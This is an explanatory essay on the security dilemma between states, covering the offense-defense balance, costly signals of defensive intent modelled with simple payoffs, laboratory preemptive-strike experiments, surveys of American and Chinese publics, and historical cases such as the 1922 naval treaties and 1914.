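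Scholars have criticised definitions of the offence-defence balance since at least 1984, when Jack Levy challenged the early ones. Keir Lieber and others later objected to Van Evera's broad version, which includes doctrine, domestic politics and diplomacy as well as technology and geography. They argued that nobody could measure so many things at once. They also thought that the central prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, was nearly true by definition.

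*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance more narrowly, as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $10 billion and the attacker would need $30 billion, the ratio is 3. If it falls to 2 after both sides acquire a new weapon, the weapon has helped the offense.

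On this definition, the offence-defence balance describes whole forces with a task to perform, so nobody has to decide whether a tank is an offensive weapon. This works better for weapons that are hard to classify. Tanks led the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but a well-placed French armoured reserve could have cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield, although such missiles look purely defensive. To judge their purpose, an observer should look at the army they protect.

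This answer requires predicting how a war would go. Lynn-Jones reports the complaint that Glaser and Kaufmann's measure ignores how the two sides' choices affect each other in battle and confuses the offense-defense balance with power and skill. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, a later study of Taiwan, Cogan and Panda had to judge drones on four indicators drawn from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, how close to optimal each side's choices are, and how each side would use its forces. They conclude that drones can help Taiwan defend itself by wearing down an invader and complicating its supply, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine. A rival can count drones far more easily than it can judge whether Taiwan will meet these conditions.

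### Does the balance predict war?

If the offense-defense balance matters as much as some of its proponents say, wars should be more common when the offense has the advantage. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compared the balance with the frequency of war. Glaser, summarizing an earlier version, reports that the frequency of war in broad historical periods runs counter to this standard prediction.

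Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether shifts in the offense-defense balance changed the likelihood of conflict, and whether the theory explained conflict better than its competitors did. They counted wars and militarized disputes across the international system. In militarized disputes, states threaten or use force, often without going to war. They then used event-count models, which estimate how the expected number of events in a period changes with conditions. The results cast doubt on offense-defense theory, but they found that other theories of international relations had important explanatory power.

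These results are strong evidence against the claim that the balance is the "master key" to war and peace. They are less useful for understanding a particular pair of rivals, because a figure for the whole system averages over very different situations. In 1914, Europe's armies expected to gain by attacking first, while the same states' navies prepared to defend themselves. Leaders also act on what they believe the balance to be, and an analyst with hindsight may code it the other way.

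The theory also does not imply that a strong defense always means fewer wars. In 1939 Britain and France had such faith in the defense that they never seriously considered attacking Germany while its army was busy in Poland. A defensive advantage on one front can make aggression on another safer, as the German foreign minister had hoped. This reconciles the theory with some of the evidence against it, but the theory is no longer simple if it has to be applied separately to each front and each government's beliefs.

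At a 2000 conference on offense-defense theory, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued for abandoning the theory because it lacked empirical support. Lynn-Jones would rather replace the search for a single balance with several theories, using different balances for the world, a region and a pair of states. Lynn-Jones's position fits the evidence better, because the tests concern the balance and how often wars occur. They don't show whether a state learns something about a rival from whether the rival's forces could carry out a particular attack.

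### Ships and bases in the Pacific

The naval agreements of 1922 limited what the American and Japanese fleets could do. The United States could not defend the Philippines, then an American colony, without being able to threaten Japan's home islands. A list of offensive weapons would not have helped, because a battleship serves attack and defense equally well. Under the agreements, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, too small to win anywhere except close to home. The United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left its larger fleet without protected bases for an attack on Japan. It refused to extend this promise to Hawaii, arguing that defenses there posed no threat to Japan.

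The arrangement depended on ship ratios as well as geography, and a proposed ratio could itself arouse suspicion. At the London naval conference in 1930, Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States held out for 60. A Japanese spokesman said that the lower ratio made it possible for America to attack, and that the Japanese people would think America wanted to keep that possibility. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio endangered Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

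## How can a state show that its intent is defensive?

A state that wants only to be safe can say so, but a greedy state has more to gain from saying the same thing. In the earlier stag hunt, a security seeker gets 4 if neither side arms and 2 if both do. Suppose that a greedy state gets 5 if only it arms, 2.5 if neither side arms, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival arms. Two states that distrust each other both arm and get 2. If a security seeker could persuade its rival not to arm, it wouldn't arm either and would get 4, a gain of 2. A greedy state that persuaded its rival not to arm would arm anyway and get 5, a gain of 3.

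A rival has little reason to believe a state that says its intent is defensive, because an aggressive state would say the same. To reassure the rival, the state needs to send a costly signal. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that such a signal is credible because it would be costly for an aggressive state to send. The cost to a defensive state adds no credibility, and if it is high, that state may not send the signal at all.

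### Why burning money does not work

Suppose a state burns money in public to back up its promise. A security seeker would burn up to 2 to be trusted, and a greedy state would burn up to 3. A greedy state would therefore be willing to match any amount that a security seeker would burn. If the rival demanded that the state burn 2.5, only greedy states would do it.

Now suppose the state scraps the landing craft and transport aircraft it would need for an invasion. This lowers its payoff by 1, because the equipment had other uses. It also takes 2.5 off whatever the state could gain by arming alone. The table shows the highest payoff each kind of state can get if its rival responds by holding back. A state that sends no signal gets 2.

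| What the state does | Security seeker | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a promise | 4 | 5 |
| Burns 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Burns 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Scraps its invasion equipment | 3 | 1.5 |

A greedy state that scraps the equipment gets 1.5 whether it then arms (5 − 2.5 − 1) or holds back (2.5 − 1). It does better by keeping the equipment and accepting an arms race. A security seeker gets 3, so it gains from scrapping the equipment if its rival responds. A rival that sees a state scrap its landing craft can conclude that the state is a security seeker.

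### Who will take the risk

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd gives a general condition for reassurance. Trustworthy states (much the same as security seekers) can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Models of this kind usually have two rounds, as Kydd's arms race model did. In the first round, each state makes a choice with limited stakes, such as whether to cut some of its forces. It then sees what its rival did, revises its estimate of the rival's intent, and makes a second choice with much higher stakes. When reassurance works, only security seekers cooperate in the first round, and each then cooperates in the second only if its rival cooperated in the first. This works only if a greedy state would lose more by pretending to be a security seeker in the first round than it could gain by cheating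 in the second, and if a security seeker is willing to risk being the only one to cooperate.

The scrapped landing craft illustrate Kydd's condition. Suppose the sender must scrap them and hold back before it knows whether the rival will reciprocate, which it thinks will happen with probability *q*. A security seeker can expect 4*q* − 1 if it sends the signal and 2 if it does nothing, so it sends the signal only if *q* is at least 3/4. A greedy state would not send it even if it were certain that the rival would reciprocate. If the signal were instead to burn money worth 1, a greedy state could expect 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − 1, and it would send the signal whenever *q* was at least 1/3. Burning money therefore attracts the wrong kind of state, because a greedy state will accept a greater risk that the rival won't reciprocate.

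A security seeker can gain from sending the signal because it can raise *q*, the chance that the other state holds back. The security seeker needs a *q* of 3/4 to send the signal, but only 2/3 to hold back without it. Suppose A seeks only security, sees a 20 per cent chance that B is greedy, and knows that B is too frightened of A to hold back. Without a signal, A expects B to arm. With one, A expects B to hold back if B seeks only security, so *q* rises to 80 per cent, which is enough to make the signal worth sending.

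But if A sees a 30 per cent chance that B is greedy, *q* can't exceed 70 per cent. A then keeps its landing craft, even though A is harmless and B would have believed the signal. A signal removes the rival's doubts about the sender, but not the sender's doubts about the rival. When both sides have serious doubts, one of them has to find a first step that would do it less harm if the other didn't reciprocate.

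A conciliatory step shows defensive intent only if it is the right size. If it is too small, greedy states will take it as well, and if it is too large, states that only want security won't risk it. Kydd argued that a step of the right size exists for any level of trust, but his critics doubt that governments can find it. Armed forces change all the time, so a rival may not notice that a few missiles have been removed. Even if it does, it may disagree with the sender about how much they mattered.

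### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals by whether the state bears the cost when it sends the signal or later, and by whether the cost depends on the state keeping its word. James Fearon had already described two of the four combinations, tied hands and sunk costs. Quek focuses mainly on threats, but the same categories apply to promises of restraint.

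| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping its word matter? | A possible example in reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Accepting sanctions in advance if it expands its army |
| Sunk | At once | No | Burning money |
| Installment | Later | No | Paying for inspections over many years |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

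Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, Quek counts the construction as a sunk cost and the upkeep as an installment cost. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the standard examples of sunk costs in the research literature and found almost none that were clear-cut.

The most promising losses a state can accept to reassure a rival are those that depend on what it does next. Suppose a state leaves a deposit worth 3, which it gets back only if it doesn't arm. A security seeker that keeps its word still gets 4. A greedy state would get 2 by arming alone and 2.5 by keeping its word, so it would keep its word too. The rival doesn't learn which kind of state it is dealing with, but it has less need to know because both kinds would keep their word.

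Somebody has to punish the state if it breaks a promise of restraint, and under anarchy there is no court to do it. A leader who makes a public threat can rely on voters at home to punish him if he backs down, which makes the threat more credible. Yoder doubts that voters do the same for promises of restraint. Publics are often hawkish and have little reason to punish a leader for going back on a concession to a rival, and experiments have found that the penalty is weaker than for threats, or absent. Allies might punish him instead, but only if he needs them and they wanted the concession. With a deposit, nobody has to collect a penalty afterward, but both sides would need to trust whoever holds it, and a state may own little that is both valuable enough and easy to hand over.

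Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. With tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, a high cost made the threat more believable but a low cost did not. Reducible costs made it more believable even when they were low. Quek did not test whether a low reducible cost also makes a *promise* more believable.

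Quek also counts civilian shelters and evacuations as reducible costs, because they reduce the losses a state would suffer if it carried out a threat to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy moved the families of American personnel out of the base at Guantanamo. Shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he received intelligence that included a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. These preparations were convincing partly because they were protective.

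### Small steps, treaties and defensive forces

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin when neither side trusts the other. A state announces a small concession, invites the rival to respond without demanding it, and then carries out the concession on schedule. If the rival responds, the next step can be somewhat larger. The state keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. Announcing the step beforehand makes it harder for the rival to miss it or attribute it to a tight budget.

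The main advantage is that the state sees its rival's reply before it risks much. In the example, the sender had to scrap its landing craft and hold back at the same time. If it could scrap them, wait, and still arm when the rival did, its expected payoff would be 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − 1. It would then need a *q* of only 1/2 instead of 3/4.

But steps small enough to be safe are also easy for a greedy state to take. Suppose the state scraps its landing craft in five stages, each of which lowers its payoff by 0.2 and reduces the gain from arming alone by another 0.5. After four stages, a greedy state could still get 2.2 by arming against a rival that trusted it, slightly more than the 2 it gets from an arms race. Pretending becomes unprofitable only at the fifth stage. A rival should therefore respond to the early stages with small steps of its own, roughly as Osgood wanted, and wait for stronger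 evidence before trusting the state.

Arms control agreements reduce the risk in another way, by having both sides give something up at once. But for the same reason, signing one may reveal little about a state's motives. Yoder argues that an agreement is a credible signal only if its terms favor the rival, since a greedy state might otherwise sign to improve its relative position.

An even bargain may still be worth having. Suppose a treaty reduces the gain from arming alone by 3 and otherwise leaves neither side worse off. A greedy state now gets 2 from arming alone and 2.5 from mutual restraint, so it prefers mutual restraint, as a security seeker does. It will keep the treaty as long as it expects its rival to, and the rival can concentrate on whether the treaty is being kept, which is easier to check than the state's motives. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*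 recommends conventional arms control there on the grounds that it can reassure an adversary while deterrence stays in place.

A state can shift to defensive forces without an agreement and still protect itself. How much the shift signals depends on what the state gives up. When offensive weapons give more protection for the money, a state that buys only defensive ones accepts less safety, and a rival should treat that choice as evidence of defensive intent. When defensive weapons give more protection for the money, choosing them reveals little, as Montgomery argued, though Yoder notes that the greediest states would still not choose them.

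### The danger of being convincing

In all three approaches, the steps that convince a rival tend to be dangerous for the state that takes them. To show that it wants only security, a state must often make itself more vulnerable to attack before it knows whether its rival is an aggressor. This is Montgomery's main objection to the claim that states can reveal their motives by changing their armed forces.

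In the example so far, a sender that restrains while its rival arms gets 0, minus the 1 it gave up to send the signal. But landing craft and aircraft that can support an invasion can also bring reinforcements to a threatened coast. Suppose that giving them up lowers the payoff from restraining alone from 0 to −4. A security seeker can then expect 4*q* − 4(1 − *q*) − 1 from sending the signal. This is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 7/8, and a government that sure of its rival hardly has a security dilemma.

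Yoder points out that a state which cuts its forces to reassure a rival also becomes weaker against everyone else, so a state with several possible enemies gives up more security by reassuring one of them. The rival may not even be the most dangerous of those enemies. It is easier for a state to persuade others of its *resolve* than of its defensive intent. A state that means to carry out a public threat loses nothing by making it, and the extra weapons it buys to support the threat may be useful anyway.

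Montgomery's objection is strong, but how strong depends on which forces the state keeps. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, with or without its landing craft, risks much less than one whose army is its only protection. Osgood's insistence on keeping the means of retaliation therefore makes sense. Montgomery's own examples include Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies, and both leaders had nuclear weapons.

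### Starting at home

A state might avoid the danger by sending its first signal in a policy area where the rival can do little harm. Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* that domestic policy is often such an area. The result of cutting an army depends heavily on whether the rival cuts its own, while the results of freeing political prisoners or letting farmers sell their crops depend mostly on conditions at home. A security seeker that wants such a reform for its own sake can go ahead even if it expects no response from abroad.

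Suppose that a reform benefits a security seeker by 1 and harms a greedy state by 1, whatever the rival does. The security seeker will reform without having to estimate *q*. The greedy state might reform to appear defensive, since being trusted is worth 3 to it, but the reform may not persuade the rival. If the greedy state sees only a one in five chance that the rival will respond with restraint, its expected gain from pretending is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. This is less than the loss of 1, so it does not reform.

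This explains how a signal can work between states that deeply distrust each other, where military signals tend to fail. The signaling state also does not need to start small. Goldfien and his co-authors find that a security seeker will carry out even a sweeping reform when it is almost certain that its rival is greedy, as long as the payoff is independent enough of the rival. A state can also begin alone, knowing that its rival will not reciprocate at first. Goldfien and his co-authors use Gorbachev's domestic reforms as their main example.

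However, a domestic policy is evidence about foreign policy only if the same governments tend to favor both. Suppose that 80 per cent of security seekers would carry out a certain reform, and 40 per cent of greedy states would too. A rival that initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the reformer was a security seeker should raise its estimate to 2/3, the threshold for restraint in the earlier table. A rival that began at 20 per cent should raise its estimate only to 1/3, which is too low for restraint but might be enough to make a modest military signal worth trying.

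An illiberal reform can also reassure a rival. In 1958 Nasser cracked down on Egypt's Communists, and American officials who had recently compared him to Hitler began to repair relations with him. They took the repression as a sign of where he stood in the Cold War. Another observer could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same arrests, which seems a real weakness of domestic signals. A state may carry out a reform for its own reasons and never learn how its rival interpreted it.

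### Can a state ever know enough?

Some realists, who see competition between states as the normal result of anarchy, doubt that any of these signals is reliable. Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behavior is a reliable guide to its intentions. If he is right, neither domestic reforms nor arms cuts can reliably show that a state's intent is defensive. In a later book, Rosato extends the argument to cases that historians often treat as examples of mutual trust, including the end of the Cold War, and says that the powers mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. Rosato (2026) concludes in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

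The realist John Mearsheimer adds that future intentions are even harder to know than present ones. A state can perhaps learn something about what its rival's leaders want today, but it can't learn what their successors will want, because nobody knows who they will be. Suppose a perfect signal shows that a rival is a security seeker now, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a greedy government takes over for good. After eight years, the chance that the rival is still a security seeker has fallen to 66 per cent, just below the threshold of 2/3.

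A state whose power is growing has a further reason to hide its aims. Yoder observes that a greedy state will often cooperate while it is weak, because open hostility would provoke stronger states into holding it back. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have behaved the same way while its economy grew. A rising state that means no harm may also look suspicious, because it can rely on others to maintain open trade and other shared benefits until it is powerful. The protectionist United States did this in the late nineteenth century, and Britain had trouble telling whether the Americans shared its aims.

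In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article. One possible answer, based on Kydd's model of reassurance, is that a state does not need to be certain of its rival's intentions. In the example, it needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival's intent is defensive before it restrains itself, so a signal that raises its confidence from 60 to 70 per cent can be useful. Even if Rosato is right that no signal is fully reliable, states could still have good reason to send and read them. Even a rising power's behavior carries some information. Yoder reports that in models of reassurance the greediest states consistently reveal themselves at once, because they want too much to wait, so a long period of cooperation at least makes it less likely that the rising power is one of them.

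In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Glaser argued that competition has risks too, so a state that is unsure of its rival's intent cannot treat an arms race as the safe choice. A government that always assumes its rivals are greedy will sometimes frighten one that would have left it alone.

These replies are more convincing about a rival's present intent than about its future intent, though the danger of a later change depends partly on how quickly the other state can respond. In the example with the changing governments, a state that had to choose once for eight years should arm. A state that could reconsider every year would face only a 5 per cent risk each time, and it could keep holding back as long as it could notice the change and rearm before the new government could attack. It would have time to do so if its rival had scrapped its landing craft, because even a greedy successor would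 have to build new ones first. The delay helps less against a rising power, which may be too strong for the other state to catch up with by the time its aims become clear.

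## What do experiments and surveys show about misread intentions?

Kydd argued that two security seekers can reassure each other however little trust they start with, provided the first step is the right size. His argument assumes that both sides reason correctly about each other's choices, which real people may not do. Researchers can test that assumption more easily in a laboratory than in diplomatic archives.

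### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University. In each game a player was either a security seeker or greedy, and had a new partner. Players knew their own type but only the odds for their partner's. The chance that the partner was a security seeker was one in three, one in two or two in three. The second round paid as follows:

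| | The partner cooperates | The partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A security seeker cooperates | $1.00 | $0 |
| A security seeker defects | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| A greedy player cooperates | $0.67 | $0 |
| A greedy player defects | $1.00 | $0.33 |

With these payments, a security seeker does better to cooperate whenever it sees more than an even chance that its partner will.

Players could not talk, so they could signal only through their choice in the first round. That round had the same structure but paid between one-fifth and twice these amounts. Each player saw the partner's choice, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize, and said how sure they were. Then they played the second round.

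As Kydd predicted, cooperating in the first round revealed more about a player's intentions when the stakes were higher. When the first round paid a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in that round were security seekers, so cooperating revealed little. When it paid twice as much, the share was nearly 85 per cent, but many security seekers would not risk cooperating. Pairs of security seekers did best when the stakes were in between.

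Even so, across all levels of trust, both members of such a pair cooperated in the second round only just over 40 per cent of the time at the best stakes. When trust was high, the figure peaked at 54 per cent. When it was low, pairs failed 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at middling stakes. The model predicted that every pair would succeed in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favored cooperation. They think the gap is too large to ignore, though they don't expect people to match a model exactly.

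Counting pairs makes people look more suspicious than they were, because a pair fails if even one player does not cooperate. If the two players chose independently, a 54 per cent success rate among pairs would mean that about 73 per cent of individual players cooperated.

Some of the caution was still a mistake. Security seekers refused to cooperate in the first round 43 per cent of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more, given how other players actually behaved. When trust was high and first-round payments were 60 per cent of second-round ones, cooperating in the first round earned 91 cents on average, compared with 65 for defecting. Some of those who refused may have disliked risk, but they also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. When their partner cooperated, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated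 themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated. Their play did not improve with practice.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than something anarchy forces on everyone. This seems right, but Jervis described a different error, which is assuming that one's own aims are obvious to others. Players in this game had little reason to assume that, because they knew their partner could judge them only by the odds, yet many were still too suspicious.

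The greedy players also departed from the theory. In the model, a greedy player cooperates in the first round and cheats in the second when trust is high. Many of the actual players did not cooperate in the first round, so early cooperation gave the other players better evidence of good intentions than the model implies.

### Striking first out of fear

Fear can also lead people to attack even when nobody can gain from attacking. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) devised a game in which two players each start with 1,500 yen and can press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press pays 100 yen, while the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. If neither presses, both keep all their money, so the only reason to press, apart from spite, is to stop the other player from pressing first.

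Almost half the players pressed the button. In a second version, only one player had a working button, and just one of the 26 people in that position pressed it. A spiteful player would have had as much reason to press in that version, so spite can explain very little of the pressing in the original game.

What the players feared is less clear. They may have thought the other player was spiteful, which was usually wrong, or afraid of them, which was often right. The game doesn't show which belief a player held, although the two call for different remedies.

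The fear was reasonable if enough other people pressed. Suppose that when both players press, each is equally likely to be first. A player who cares only about money should then press if the chance that the other player will attack is above 18 per cent. Almost half the players attacked, so pressing was the better choice, but only because so many others pressed too. The table compares this game with two later versions in which one person faced another.

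| Version | Starting sum | Loss if attacked | Chance of attack above which pressing pays | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| 2016 | 500 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the 2017 version, pressing lost money on average, so those players were more afraid than they should have been. The 2016 version is harder to explain because pressing needed the strongest justification there, yet people did it about twice as often as in 2017. An attack cost the victim four fifths of the starting sum in 2016 and half of it in 2017, so players may have paid more attention to how much they could lose than to how likely they were to lose it. The experiments also differed in other ways, and three data points are too few to settle this.

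*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a replication with 176 students at Hokkaido University, who were grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other group. The rate was 30 per cent among men and 5 per cent among women. Groups based on taste in painting have no history of grievances, so the result is weak evidence of how citizens of two rival powers would treat each other. It does suggest that people can attack out of fear without disliking the other side.

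### When one side is stronger

Governments decide in groups, and their rivals are often weaker or stronger than they are. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 399 students played alone or in groups of three, with five minutes to decide what to do. Lone players struck about as often against a group as against another individual, and groups struck other groups at a similar rate. Groups facing a lone player struck about twice as often. The experimenters had expected people to strike more often when they faced a group.

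Mifune and his co-authors offer two explanations. Each member of a defeated group lost 400 yen, so a lone attacker could cause three times the loss it risked. Alternatively, the groups may have assumed that anyone facing three people would be frightened enough to strike first. If so, they were wrong, because lone players were no quicker to attack a group. The stronger side would then have attacked because it overestimated how much it frightened the weaker one, which is the reverse of Butterfield's problem.

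A third possibility is that strength makes threats look larger. Drawing on experiments in the United States and China, Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that a sense of national power leads people to rely on gut feeling when they assess threats, and so to overestimate them. A state that builds up its forces to feel safer might therefore see more danger than before.

Fear doesn't always lead to attack. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports three experiments with a group version of the game. Players who faced a potential threat felt both intense fear and hope, but in the basic game this did not change how they behaved. They tended to strike first only in the versions that gave the groups leaders or a way to punish. Every government has both, so it would be useful to know whether they make people more willing to act on fear they already have.

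Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, found that the wish to protect one's own group motivates attacks on groups that might be dangerous. When they removed the danger in the laboratory, aggression disappeared. Like the single-button game, the experiment is strong evidence about motives but a poor guide to policy, because no outside authority can disarm a state.

States can still reduce what they would lose by being attacked first. In the original button game, where that loss was 1,000 yen, a player gained on average by pressing if the chance that the other player would attack was above 18 per cent. Cutting the loss to 300 yen would raise that threshold to 50 per cent. Missile submarines limit a nuclear power's losses from a first strike in much the same way.

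### Taking the rival's point of view

The players in these games were strangers with no past, but surveys can ask the citizens of real rivals what they think of each other. In 1961 the social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke conversational Russian, reported on a visit to the Soviet Union. He described a "mirror image" in which the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was curiously like the American picture of them. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, sees the same pattern today, with Washington and Beijing each describing the other as expansionist. Bronfenbrenner's account is one traveler's observation and cannot show how common the distortion was, but it suggested the obvious remedy of getting each side to see things as the other did.

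In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used a survey experiment on the Chinese and American publics to test whether empathy eases the security dilemma. Both publics reasoned as the security dilemma predicts, and the Chinese respondents did so more strongly. Asking people to take the rival's perspective changed their policy preferences, but often toward escalation rather than cooperation. The researchers conclude that international relations scholars have overstated how much empathy helps.

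Someone who already thinks the rival is greedy will probably imagine greedy plans when asked to take the rival's perspective. Abbe warns that taking an adversary's perspective can also make matters worse when people already feel threatened. Even someone who correctly sees that a rival is frightened may have reason to arm, because a frightened rival is likely to arm too.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports contrary results. It reanalyzes survey and experimental data from China and the United States and reports that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation. It also reports that this effect has little to do with how people perceive the security dilemma, and that nationalism predicts hawkish views more consistently. I give the peer-reviewed experiment more weight, but the disagreement suggests that the average effect depends a good deal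 on the questions and on who answers them.

The difference between the two publics is also hard to interpret. Abbe reviews research in which American observers tend to explain behavior by the actor's character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. This suggests that Americans would be quicker to mistake a frightened rival for a hostile one. But Kertzer and his co-authors found stronger security dilemma thinking in China. One possible reason is that a low opinion of the rival matters more than how people usually explain behavior, since Abbe reports that Chinese observers view the United States more negatively than Americans view China.

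Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies through parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted some respondents to think about one factor that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive forces, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, or the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts readily reduced the sense of threat.

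The survey results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to calm a rivalry with better explanations, since reminding people of reasons for calm did little. They are weaker evidence against Jervis's claim that distinguishable forces ease the dilemma, because a survey prompt doesn't change the rival's forces. The laboratory results fit this reading, since changing what the other player could do nearly ended the attacks in the button game.

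### Who believes an assurance?

A reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more credible, according to work by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) that Patell and Guest (2026) cite in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Patell and Guest suggest that this is because observers may be more inclined to believe a state with a good record, and because such a state has a reputation to lose if it breaks its word. Reputation helps least where a rivalry is already bitter, because a state must already have a good reputation to benefit from it.

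Groups may also be slow to notice that a rival has changed. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) ran a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals did and changed them less when they received new information. First impressions may therefore outweigh any later signal. The experiment does not directly show how groups judge promises of restraint, but if the same pattern holds, a cabinet already convinced of a rival's hostility would be harder to persuade than its members individually.

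### Can students stand in for governments?

Most of these studies used students playing for a few dollars or citizens answering questions, not officials responsible for a country's defense. Yoder and Haynes argue that their support for Kydd's mechanism probably applies to officials too, because if officials reason more carefully than students, the mechanism should work at least as well for them. The low rate of cooperation they found is less certain to apply, because officials might cooperate more.

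They might also do worse in the button game. Yoder and Haynes mention a 2006 comparison by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz in which military officers gathered less information than students and were more reluctant to do nothing, and neither habit would encourage restraint.

Broader evidence suggests that leaders don't differ greatly from ordinary citizens. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Many of the gaps in their attitudes came from elites' characteristics, such as demographic makeup, rather than their expertise. In three large experiments, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, found that groups were just as prone as individuals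 to several biases that favor conflict, including the tendency to see intent behind what others do.

Time is a more important difference. Players in the button game who mean to strike usually do so within a second, while a government may have months. In *Shooting from the Hip*, a set of four studies including a time-pressure experiment, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer find that intuition favors retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends toward diplomacy. The button games may therefore be a better guide to a crisis than to a slow arms race. Yet the groups of three had five minutes to talk, and those facing a lone player still struck more than anyone else.

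Unlike the players, governments can also talk to each other, carry out inspections, send spies and deal with the same rival for decades. A player who misjudged a partner in Yoder and Haynes's experiment had no chance to repair the relationship. These advantages should make trust easier to build between governments, but governments also have old grievances, which the experiment left out too.

Leaders seem to understand costly signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved the members thought a state was. But members differed widely in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. If the same is true of reassurance,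 a concession that convinces one government may fail to convince the next.

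## What does the historical record show?

Historians must infer what a government wanted from what it did and wrote. Conduct alone seldom reveals the motive, because fear and ambition can lead to the same hostile acts. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, described what the archives should contain if two states were in a security dilemma. Both governments would be preoccupied with defending themselves. They would regret the conflict and look for ways to ease it, though each would worry that the other might mistake reasonableness for weakness. They would pass up chances to expand unless they thought their safety required it. Because fear of exploitation would be the main obstacle to a settlement, much of the conflict would have disappeared if each side could have read the other's files.

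A state's reaction to concessions is useful evidence of its intent, since a greedy state is likely to demand more rather than make concessions in return. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American correspondent that Moscow would meet Western concessions with further demands. Historians can also check whether a government bought offensive forces when defensive ones would have been enough to protect it.

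Even good records can leave a government's motive unclear, because it may pursue a defensive aim by offensive means. Research from the 1990s suggests that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the United States over West Berlin, which makes his motive look offensive. But Jervis thinks Khrushchev wanted to apply that pressure mainly to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, and neither aim did much harm to vital American interests. Whether the missile crisis counts as a security dilemma depends on how far the historian traces the reasons behind Khrushchev's decision.

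### 1914 and the belief in the offensive

By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railways gave defenders a large advantage, but Europe's generals believed attackers had it. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) calls this belief the "cult of the offensive" and counts its effects among the main causes of the First World War. Military leaders persuaded civilians that a decisive attack would win the next war quickly, and all the European powers adopted offensive doctrines.

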